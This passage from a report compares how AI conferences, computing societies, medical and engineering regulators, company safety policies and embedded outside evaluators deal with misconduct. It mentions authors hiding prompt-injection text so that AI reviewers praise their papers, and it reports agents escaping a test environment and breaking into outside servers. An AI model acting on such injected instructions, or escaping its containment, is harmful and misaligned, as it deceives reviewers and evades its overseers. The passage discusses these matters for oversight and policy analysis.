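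NeurIPS was less strict with its 2025 papers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company GPTZero had found invented citations in accepted NeurIPS papers. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, NeurIPS and ICLR both consider such citations grounds for rejection or retraction. However, there appears to be no public record of NeurIPS withdrawing any of these papers. For 2026, it told authors that invented citations violate its Code of Conduct. ACM banned a professor for a year over an unpublished paper with invented citations, whereas ICLR and ACL only removed papers with this fault.

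Some authors try to cheat by hiding text in a paper that instructs an AI reviewer to praise it. ICML used the same technique, known as prompt injection, to catch reviewers. NeurIPS strictly prohibits authors from doing this, AAAI lists it among its punishable offences, and CVPR added statements about it to its 2026 rules for reviewers. None of the three appears to have published how many authors it has punished for it. NeurIPS also describes a grey area in which authors adjust their visible wording to get better reviews from a language model. It only warns reviewers about this, probably because nobody could reliably distinguish it from ordinary good writing.

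### The OpenReview leak

ICLR had to deal with collusion during a review period in 2025. On 27 November it learned of a fault in OpenReview that revealed the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but somebody had already collected details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers and circulated them. A commenter then posted reviewers' identities on 600 papers. According to ICLR (2025), outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and people might have been exploiting the fault since 11 November.

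ICLR could not establish who had influenced which score, so it acted on every paper. It froze discussions, reset all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair. Like AAAI's later change to how it assigned reviewers, this limited the damage without requiring proof against any individual. It also erased changes that reviewers had made for good reasons after reading authors' replies.

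ICLR handled individual offenders separately. ICLR and OpenReview both banned the person who had spread the names. In its March account, ICLR wrote that it had investigated every report of collusion, threats and harassment, banned offending members of its community and rejected their papers. It gave no numbers and did not say how long the bans would last. Many of the cases involved people from outside the ICLR community, who had no submissions that ICLR could reject.

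### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

In March 2026 NeurIPS tried to exclude researchers because of where they worked, but its authority to do so soon proved limited. In the handbook it released on 23 March, it wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing institutions under US sanctions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the rule affected various Chinese technology groups.

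Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on researchers in China not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. Some senior researchers declined roles at the conference. Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, publicly refused to review for NeurIPS that year, despite having no link to a sanctioned institution or country, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

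NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, four days after publishing the rule. NeurIPS (2026) said its handbook had linked to a US government search tool that covered many more restrictions than it had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had not meant to go beyond its legal duties. This is plausible, since the organisers had little to gain from a wider ban. The threat of a boycott probably made them correct the mistake faster.

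NeurIPS narrowed the rule but kept it. The foundation that runs the conference is under US jurisdiction and still has to comply with US sanctions, even though the main 2026 meeting is in Sydney. NeurIPS described its corrected policy as consistent with those of ACM and IEEE. A later version of the handbook cuts the section on eligible institutions to one line referring readers to US State Department guidelines.

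Governments can change such limits. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under trade embargoes. The reversal let IEEE's journals continue to review and copy-edit work from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could have said whether it had asked for an exemption.

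The episode shows how much organisers depend on the people they govern. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, and no large AI conference could easily replace the reviewers of a whole country. Researchers may accept that a conference rejects papers by people who broke a promise, but the NeurIPS rule excluded people for their employer's legal status rather than for misconduct.

### Why these penalties are quick

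Conferences can finish these cases within a single round of reviewing. ACM took 7.7 months on average to resolve a publishing complaint, and the ISCA investigation ended 20 months after the first requests.

| Case | Papers rejected | Main evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | 19 | Reviews, or their absence | None reported |
| ICLR 2026 | Part of 779 | References that do not exist | Yes |
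| ICML 2026 | 497 | Hidden phrases in reviews | None announced |
| ACL 2026 | Over 100 | References that do not exist | None announced, but authors may resubmit |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | 178, with 123 more at risk | Detector scores and authors' declarations | Only for the 123 |

The main reason is that the organisers already had the evidence. The papers and reviews were on the conference's own system, and the organisers could check thousands of them with the same software, without finding a witness or asking an employer for records. In the ISCA case, by contrast, the proof was in private messages and on people's devices. Collusion remains difficult for AI conferences to punish for the same reason. AAAI's evidence of reciprocal bidding has not yet led to any announced penalty. ICLR could act faster after the leak because people reported the approaches they had received.

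The organisers also control what the offender wants, a place at the conference. Nobody has a right to a place at ICML, and its *LLM Policy* warned reviewers that breaking the rules could get their own submissions rejected. The program chairs could therefore reject 497 papers without a vote by a governing body, whereas ACM's Council needs the votes of three-fourths of its members to expel one person. Rejection is also a smaller penalty than expulsion or a 15-year ban. A mistaken rejection does less lasting damage because the authors can usually submit the paper to another conference within months.

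These conferences decide cases without a hearing. Chairs have to choose papers by a fixed date, and full hearings for ICML's 398 reciprocal reviewers would have taken far longer than the review period. NeurIPS's 2024 policy, which covers penalties as serious as a permanent ban, provides for a board vote and an appeal, but the quick procedure in its handbook does not.

Skipping the hearing is easiest to defend when the evidence is hard to dispute, as with ICML's phrases or a reference that three people have failed to find. It is much harder to defend for the 22 position papers that NeurIPS rejected because a detector contradicted the authors' declarations or because the authors had made no declaration. Asking those authors for the drafts it requested from the other 123 teams would have taken NeurIPS little effort.

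## Licences in medicine and engineering, and why software has almost none

Unlike a computing conference, a medical regulator often starts with only a patient's account of what went wrong. The law therefore lets it demand records from hospitals and others who may not want to hand them over. The law also makes the regulator's heaviest penalty, the loss of a licence, apply with every employer at once.

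### How a medical licence works

Each American state has a Medical Practice Act, which defines unprofessional conduct and gives a medical board the power to license and discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists common grounds for discipline, including neglecting a patient, falling below the state's standard of care, prescribing too many drugs, fraud and sexual misconduct. On California's board, eight doctors and seven members of the public decide cases, whereas ACM and AAAI leave such decisions to their own members.

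The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates all doctors in the United Kingdom. The Medical Act 1983 requires it to consider every concern that reaches it, including those it learns of from the news media. AAAI's Executive Council, by contrast, can ignore a report under its ethics code.

Anyone can complain about a doctor, and the public made about 65% of the 9,707 complaints that California received in the year to June 2025, according to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Another 727 were reports required by state law, such as those from hospitals that had disciplined a doctor or insurers that had settled a malpractice claim. The board can therefore learn of a dangerous doctor even if no patient complains. No law requires a software company to tell ACM or IEEE that one of its products has injured somebody.

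The GMC and California's board can compel people to provide evidence, whereas ACM and IEEE can only ask for it. Under *Part V Fitness to Practise and Medical Ethics* of the Medical Act, the GMC can require anyone who appears to have relevant information or documents to supply them. If they don't comply within 14 days, it can ask a court for an order. A separate power covers the doctor under investigation, who may have to face a tribunal for refusing. The GMC cannot demand anything that a civil court could not, or anything that other laws forbid people to disclose. California's board can obtain records by subpoena.

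**Hearings.** After a GMC investigation, two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, review the evidence. They can close the case, give advice or a warning, agree restrictions on the doctor's practice, or refer the doctor to a tribunal. The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which works separately from the GMC's investigators, runs the tribunals. A tribunal hears both sides and decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired and, if so, what to do about it. Either side can appeal to the courts. In California, lawyers from the state Attorney General's office bring formal charges, and an administrative law judge hears a contested case before the board makes its decision. Both systems separate prosecuting from judging more clearly than ACM's 2022 procedure did.

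Regulators can also act before a hearing. American boards can suspend a doctor at once if patients face immediate harm. In the UK an interim tribunal can suspend or restrict a doctor while the GMC investigates, and must review the order regularly.

Patients can look up a doctor's licence on the California board's website, which handled 2.8 million searches in the year to June 2025. The Federation of State Medical Boards notifies a state board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of the board's doctors, to stop doctors from escaping their record by moving. The federal government keeps a separate database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals must check before they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. It covers the whole country, but the public cannot see doctors' names in it, so it is as closed to patients as ACM's sanctions database is to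 researchers.

In California, practising medicine without a valid licence is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 2052*). British law concentrates on deception, and section 49A of the *Medical Act 1983* makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to pretend to hold a licence to practise. Both laws stop a doctor who has lost their licence from carrying on as before under a sympathetic employer.

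### How often doctors lose their licences

The latest annual figures come from the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, and the General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026), which covers 2025. The numbers in brackets are rates per 1,000 doctors. The California rates use the 155,303 licences active in June 2025.

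| | California, year to June 2026 | United Kingdom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 155,303 | 410,566 |
| Complaints | 12,047 (78) | 13,465 (33) |
| Licence revoked, or doctor struck off | 40 (0.26) | 48 (0.12) |
| Doctor gave up the licence during a case | 90 (0.58) | 27 (0.07) |
| Suspended as a final penalty | 3 (0.02) | 68 (0.17) |
| Probation, conditions or agreed restrictions | 121 (0.78) | 67 (0.16) |
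| Public reprimand or warning | 118 (0.76) | 121 (0.29) |

California rarely suspends a doctor at the end of a case because it prefers probation, during which the doctor works under supervision or other conditions. It more often suspends doctors temporarily while their cases are pending, and in the year to June 2025 it issued or recorded 56 interim and other suspension orders of this kind.

Even the lower of the two complaint rates is far above any in computing. ACM receives at most 0.1 complaints a year under its Code for every 1,000 members. Some of the difference is unrelated to how well the bodies work, because patients, unlike most victims of faulty software, usually know whom to complain about. Many medical complaints also lead to no action. California classed 1,327 of its complaints in the year to June 2025 as outside its authority.

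The GMC closed 12,146 of the 13,465 concerns it assessed in 2025, or 90%, without a formal investigation. APS, the physics society, also dismissed most of its complaints that year, so a high dismissal rate does not by itself show that a professional body is avoiding its duty. Of the 7,584 complaints that California's complaint unit closed in the year to June 2025, it could not act on 35%, found too little evidence in 21%, found no violation in 20%, and closed 19% because the complainant did not respond.

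The larger contrast with computing is in why doctors lose their licences. California's board took 364 actions against doctors that year, and 136 (37%) were for gross negligence or incompetence. Another 41 were for inappropriate prescribing. These are penalties for doing the job dangerously, and there appears to be no public case of a computing society imposing one. In the UK, more than 90% of tribunal cases involved misconduct, a criminal conviction or both. Misconduct can include serious failures of care as well as dishonesty or sexual offences, so the figures do not show how many doctors tribunals punished for bad medicine.

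The California board spent about $60 million of its $78 million budget on enforcement in the year to June 2025. Most of the money came from the fees that doctors must pay to renew their licences. ACM spends a tiny fraction of that on legal and investigative fees. A voluntary society that charged members enough to fund a medical board's caseload would probably lose many of them.

### Why critics think boards do too little

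Public Citizen, an American consumer group, ranks medical boards by how often they take action that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise, including revocation, suspension, restriction and surrender of a licence while under investigation, but not probation. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook) counted 1,196 such actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. The average for 2021 to 2023 was 0.81 a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and Indiana's was 0.17.

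Oshel and Steinbrook argue that doctors in Ohio are not 11 times worse than doctors in the state next door, so the boards must differ. If every board had matched Ohio's rate, there would have been 2,803 serious actions in 2023. They also cite a federal study of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008, which found that 13.5% suffered an adverse event and 44% of these events were preventable. That amounts to about 59,000 preventable events in a month, while all the boards together take roughly 100 serious actions a month. The gap is very large, although most preventable events do not show that one doctor deserves to lose a licence, since a hospital's systems may be at fault.

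The ranking depends on the quality of the federal data. It shows no serious actions in 2023 by the Pennsylvania board for medical doctors, but the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 16 suspensions by its State Board of Medicine that year, not counting three that it stayed. Some may concern other occupations that the board licenses, but the board was clearly disciplining people. It may have failed to report its decisions to the data bank, which would be a different but also serious failure, because other states and hospitals rely on those reports.

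The rates also understate discipline per person, because many doctors hold licences in several states. Young, Pei and colleagues, in *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*, counted 1,082,187 licensed doctors, so the 1,196 actions in 2023 come to about 1.1 per 1,000 doctors. But several states may act against the same doctor. Neither effect explains an elevenfold difference between neighbouring states, so Oshel and Steinbrook are probably right that some boards are much more lenient than others.

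A medical board with full legal powers can still miss a dangerous doctor. A nurse complained to the Michigan authorities about Farid Fata, a cancer specialist who was giving chemotherapy to people who did not need it. The state closed its investigation, and Fata went on harming patients for two more years, until an office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2013 and federal authorities stepped in. A court later sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

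Boards are also slow. California cases that reach the Attorney General take an average of 1,131 days, just over three years, from complaint to outcome. Pulse's *GMC fitness-to-practise hearings taking nearly two years to process* reports, from a review by the body that oversees the GMC, that the median British case took 95 weeks, about 22 months, in the year to September 2025, and that 180 cases had been open for three years or more. The 20 months that ACM and IEEE took over ISCA 2019 was not slow by this standard.

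### The medical counterpart of ACM

ACM's counterpart in American medicine is the American Medical Association (AMA), not a state licensing board. The AMA is a voluntary association, and most American doctors do not belong to it. It has had a code of ethics since its founding in 1847, and its Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs can censure, suspend or expel members. An expelled doctor can go on practising, because states issue medical licences.

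A medical society can pass its findings to bodies with more power. Federal law requires professional societies to report certain disciplinary actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, where licensing boards and hospitals can find them. California requires similar reports, but few come from societies. The Medical Board of California received 127 such reports in the year to June 2025, two from societies and 96 from hospitals and clinics. Employers know far more about their doctors' work than an association does, and the same is surely true of employers of software developers.

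The British Medical Association is likewise separate from the regulator, the General Medical Council. It runs a confidential support service for doctors under investigation, which the Council pays for. IEEE's committee, by contrast, is nominally responsible for both discipline and support.

### Engineers and the industrial exemption

Engineering is closer to computing, and American states license engineers too. Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907. A Professional Engineer's licence typically requires an accredited degree, four years of experience and passes in two exams. Licensed engineers can sign and seal designs, and the seal identifies a person responsible for the design. Officials generally refuse building plans without a seal.

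In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, but Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the structural design, which barred them from practising in the state.

Most American engineers, about four in five by the usual estimate, have no licence and never come under such a board. Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products and do not offer their services to the public. Supporters of this industrial exemption argue that an individual licence would add cost without much protection, because the company is already liable for defective products and product safety laws often apply as well.

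In September 2018, too much gas entered low-pressure pipes in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, causing fires and explosions that killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. The utility's plans for work on the pipes had omitted a critical step, and no licensed engineer had to approve them because the state exempted utilities from that requirement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and urged Massachusetts to end the exemption, which the state did within months. The board later made the same recommendation to other states. A licensed engineer might also have missed the step, but would have had a personal reason to check for it.

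In Canada, provincial regulators license engineers and protect the title. APEGA regulates engineers and geoscientists in Alberta. Its investigators closed 41 cases in 2024, covering 152 allegations, in a median of 255 days. A case may end with a dismissal, a mediated agreement, an admission with agreed penalties, or referral to a formal hearing. APEGA's figures do not show how many of the 41 ended in a penalty. Its investigative committee can suspend an engineer while a case continues, which it did three times in 2023 and not at all in 2024.

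APEGA regulates more than 50,000 people, so it closed fewer than one case per 1,000 of them. That rate is much closer to those in computing than to those in medicine, even though APEGA has legal powers. Few members of the public deal directly with the engineer who designed a bridge or a pipeline. APEGA has tried to compensate by giving priority to complaints about unskilled work, which may pose a greater danger to the public, and by accepting anonymous complaints when public safety is at risk.

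### The attempt to license software engineers

In the 1990s ACM and the IEEE Computer Society worked together to establish software engineering as a profession. This effort produced their joint code of ethics for software engineers and a project to write down the field's body of knowledge. In 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline it would license. There was no exam in the subject, so the first applicants qualified through long experience and references. Ontario's regulator began to license software engineers at about the same time.

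ACM's Council came out against licensing in May 1999 because it considered licensing premature and thought it would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In 2000 ACM withdrew from the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society, because the committee had become too closely identified with licensing. By then the Council also argued that the Professional Engineer model, developed around civil engineering, did not fit the way people develop software in industry. It held that licences would give the public false assurance of competence, even if the field's body of knowledge matured, and would shut out many of the best software engineers. The general exam that all applicants had to pass covered subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which many programmers had never studied.

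Two groups that advised ACM strengthened its case against licensing software engineers. David Notkin, Michael Gorlick and Mary Shaw assessed the body of knowledge project and concluded in 2000 that its structure would not let it meet the field's needs, with or without licensing. A task force under John Knight and Nancy Leveson considered software that lives depend on, where the argument for licensing is strongest, and advised against licensing software engineers under the existing model.

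Supporters replied that a licence sets a minimum and does not certify excellence. David Parnas, who had started a software engineering programme at McMaster University in Ontario, argued that the fundamentals an engineer needs, such as mathematics and principles of design, do not go out of date with each new programming language. On this view, the field could test people on the basics before it agreed on everything else. The Texas board also pointed out that state law already restricted who could offer engineering services, and that people were offering services under the name of software engineering.

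Medicine gives some support to both sides. Farid Fata had a licence, so a licence does not guarantee good conduct. But ACM objected mainly to the test for entering the profession, and a licence also allows a regulator to remove somebody who has proved dangerous. The 136 California actions over negligence or incompetence are examples of this second use. Exams that omit useful subjects or include useless ones do not weaken the case for using licences in this way.

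ACM's point that software engineering lacked an accepted body of knowledge does matter for enforcement, because it would have made it hard for a licensing board to judge negligence. To find a doctor negligent, a medical board asks experts in the same specialty what a competent doctor would have done. Software engineers in 1999 disagreed about how much testing a product needed and which methods worked. Without an accepted standard of care, a board would have struggled to tell incompetence from a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Proposals to license AI developers face the same difficulty, in a field that changes even faster.

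Texas eventually got its exam in April 2013, when the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams for all the states, first offered one in software engineering. Several state boards had requested it, and IEEE supported the work. The exam drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings. In 2018 NCEES announced that it would discontinue the exam, and it held the last one in April 2019. It does not appear to have published a total that includes the final two sittings. More than a million people were working as software developers in the United States at the time.

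The industrial exemption probably explains most of this failure. A developer at a software company could lawfully work without a licence, and employers did not ask for one. Officials did not require a program to carry an engineer's seal before it could run. Developers therefore had nothing to gain from passing the exam, except perhaps those who worked as consultants or expert witnesses. The low numbers are weak evidence about whether licensing would improve software, because the United States never made a licence compulsory for people who write it inside a company.

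Regulators have also had trouble defending the title "engineer". Oregon's engineering board fined a man $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights to officials and called himself an engineer. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the state's restriction on the word violated his freedom of speech. In Alberta, the engineering regulator, APEGA, went to court to stop technology companies from employing "software engineers" without licences. A judge refused one such request in November 2023, ruling that APEGA had no exclusive right to the title when its users did not imply that they were licensed. Within weeks the province changed the law to let anyone call themselves a software engineer. Technology companies had complained that the restriction made it harder to recruit, since their competitors elsewhere used the title freely.

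### Chartered and certified status

The United Kingdom and Australia have a form of recognition between membership and a licence. A professional body assesses a person's qualifications and experience and grants a title, which it can take away. Anyone may do the same work without the title. In the UK, anyone may call themselves an engineer, but only people on the national register may use the title Chartered Engineer. The Engineering Council keeps the register and allows bodies such as the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and BCS, the chartered institute for computing, to assess candidates. BCS also awards its own title, Chartered IT Professional.

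Losing such a title could hurt a consultant who bids for contracts more than losing ordinary membership would, since some clients ask for the title. It would matter less to a developer whose employer never asked for it.

Few disciplinary decisions are public. IET's *Disciplinary Panel Decisions*, a web page for suspensions and expulsions, lists only the expulsion of a chartered engineer on 7 October 2024. It gives the person's name and former titles but not the offence. IET has roughly 150,000 members, so if the page is complete, expulsion is about as rare there as at ACM. Like IEEE's notices, the entry shows that the body enforces its rules but not which ones. BCS does not appear to publish a comparable list.

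The Australian Computer Society (ACS), which certifies computing professionals, accepts complaints from anyone about any of its members. According to ACS's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, a complainant submits a form with evidence. If ACS substantiates the complaint, it goes to a Disciplinary Committee, which can impose sanctions, and the member can sometimes appeal. ACS holds members accountable for their professional services as well as their behaviour, so its written procedure is better suited to complaints about bad software than IEEE's reporting rules are. There appears to be no public record of ACS expelling anyone over bad software, or of how many complaints it receives.

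The Post Office Horizon scandal should have tested these bodies in the UK. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, many of them based on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison or lost their homes. In 2019 the High Court found that the system had contained bugs that could make money appear to be missing.

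BCS called for courts to change how they treat evidence from computers. But neither BCS, IET nor any other computing or engineering body appears to have publicly disciplined a member over Horizon. They had some good reasons to hold back, since they could discipline someone responsible only if that person was a member, and a public inquiry and a police investigation were under way. They may have opened confidential cases. ACM's procedure would have allowed it to hold back for much the same reasons.

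Solicitors in England and Wales need permission to practise, including those who prosecuted people for the Post Office. The Solicitors Regulation Authority could investigate them whether or not they had joined a society, and could seek to end their right to practise. No British body had those powers over the people who built and maintained Horizon. While the inquiry was taking evidence, the Authority had more than 20 investigations open into solicitors and law firms that had worked on the cases, but it put off most of its decisions until the inquiry had finished.

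## What these bodies could do about unsafe AI work

No computing society appears to have publicly disciplined anyone over a dangerous system, so only an invented example can show how their rules would apply.

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a leading AI company in California oversees the tests that a model must pass before release. One test shows that a new model gives a novice practical help in making a biological weapon. The manager leaves this result out of the report to executives, and the company releases the model. Two months later, an engineer on the testing team finds the original logs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the model in an attack. The manager belongs to ACM, IEEE and AAAI and has published at NeurIPS. Few developers belong to any of these societies, so the memberships are a generous assumption.

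Most of the requirements that the ACM and AAAI codes set for people who build systems depend on judgement, such as how often to reassess a risk. Hiding a result is more clearly a violation. Principle 1.3 of the AAAI code, which AAAI copied from ACM, lists deliberately misleading claims and falsified data as violations. Principle 2.5 requires people to report any issue that might create a major risk to "appropriate parties". An engineer who complained about a hidden result would therefore have a strong case under the rules.

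| Body | Do its rules cover the manager? | Could it decline the case? | What evidence could it get? | What could the manager lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Yes, as a member | Yes, on several grounds | Interviews and documents that people volunteer | Membership and the right to publish with ACM |
| IEEE | Yes, as a member | Yes, and it probably would | Whatever the two sides present at a hearing | Membership, perhaps with a public notice |
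| AAAI | Yes, as a member | Yes, without giving a reason | Its rules don't say | Membership and papers at its conference |
| NeurIPS | Only for papers and conduct at the conference | Yes | The paper, the reviews and the authors' replies | Papers, reviewing work and future attendance |
| An engineering licensing board | Not unless the manager has a licence | It would probably have no authority | Little, without authority over the case | Nothing that the job requires |
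| An imaginary AI board with a medical board's powers | Yes | Only after assessing the complaint | Company records and witnesses, by legal order | The right to do this work for any employer |

ACM could decline the case because the company has a more substantial interest in the matter, or because the state has opened an investigation. If ACM took it, the engineer would have to supply the logs, which belong to the company. The Code allows people to disclose such material only to "appropriate authorities", and it is unclear whether ACM is one. ACM would also send the manager a copy of the complaint. Few people could have seen the logs, so the manager would probably guess who complained.

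The 2022 procedure allows but does not require ACM to disclose information from a case for safety or security purposes. ACM could use this power to warn a regulator about the test result before deciding whether the manager broke the Code. A warning might do the public more good than an expulsion.

IEEE would probably reject a report the engineer made through its reporting line, as it would in the example of the unsafe brakes, but the engineer could still file a complaint under the bylaw on member discipline. At AAAI, the Executive Council could ignore the report, and the manager could resign before a hearing.

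NeurIPS would have no case unless the company had also submitted a paper, because releasing a model is not a submission to the conference. Even then, reviewers would see only the paper, which would not include the missing result. If the organisers learned of the deception, their most useful penalty might be a letter to the employer, because in this example the executives don't know what the manager did. The letter would achieve nothing if the executives had ordered the omission.

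An engineering board could do no more than the societies, because the manager needs no licence for the job. A board with a medical regulator's powers could demand the logs and the manager's messages, suspend the manager while it investigated, and then end the manager's career in the field. But it might take years, as medical boards do, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime unless the board or another regulator could order its withdrawal.

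A publication ban would have little effect on the manager. AI companies publish much of their important work on their own websites, including reports on new models and their risks. Anthropic self-published a risk report in February 2026, and the nonprofit evaluator METR self-published its review of part of that report. A ban from ACM or NeurIPS would keep the manager's name off some conference papers, but the company could still publish whatever it liked.

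### Company policies and outside assessors

In late 2026, the manager has most to fear from the employer. The leading AI companies promise in their safety policies to test models for severe dangers and to add safeguards when they find them. METR's comparison of these policies, updated in December 2025, lists the commitments they share. Leaving out a dangerous result would break any such policy, and the company could fire the manager, a heavier penalty than expulsion from a society. However, the company writes the policy, can change it, and judges whether anyone has broken it.

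Outside assessors are a newer check. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, with freedom to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

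Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

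METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This right is valuable because readers can at least learn that METR disagrees with a redaction.

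Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

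OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

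Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the same criticism but welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit anyone. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), this could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. The public knows about this dispute because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

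Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, more than the companies publicly admitted. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, a reasonable fear since METR now works inside both. But another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

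There is some evidence that outside review works when companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In separate work, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. All the companies took part voluntarily.

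In the invented example, METR's team at Anthropic would have a fair chance of finding the hidden result, because its members can use the same tools as the risk team and talk to the engineers. At OpenAI, a test about biological weapons would fall outside the topics that Apollo and Transluce have described. An assessor who found the result could report it to the company's leaders and publish a finding, but could not withdraw the model or punish the manager.

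### Whom an employee can safely tell

The engineer who found the logs could also go to the authorities. The European Union, California and New York all require AI companies to disclose some safety information, and all three protect some employees who report dangers.

| | What the company must do | Who has protection | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act and whistleblower directive | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models, and report serious incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | The employer's internal channel, a designated authority, or in limited cases the public |
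| California: SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| New York: RAISE Act and general labour law | From 2027, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Employees and some contractors in any industry | A supervisor or a public body |

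The engineer in the example works on safety tests, so SB 53 would protect them if they reported to California's attorney general. The law also requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. A colleague in sales who found the same logs would not have SB 53's protection and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The company pays the fine, which is tiny for firms of this size, since IT之家 reports that investors are expected to value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The law also excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, a defence the company could try if the executives didn't know about the deleted result. The law sets no penalty for the manager who deceived them.

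The disclosure rules require prompt reports of incidents, but a worrying test result is not necessarily an incident. An outside authority might therefore learn of such a result only if the company included it in a published assessment or an employee came forward.

These laws do not protect disclosures to professional societies. An employee who sent confidential logs to ACM or IEEE could lose the protection they would have had if they had sent the logs to the attorney general. The California law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients either.

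In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

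OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers leaked trade secrets or did their jobs too candidly for their employer. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But even if OpenAI was right about the policy, the firings could make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors, who depend on candid conversations. The researchers said the company's communications about the firings had already had this effect.

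### The bills before Congress

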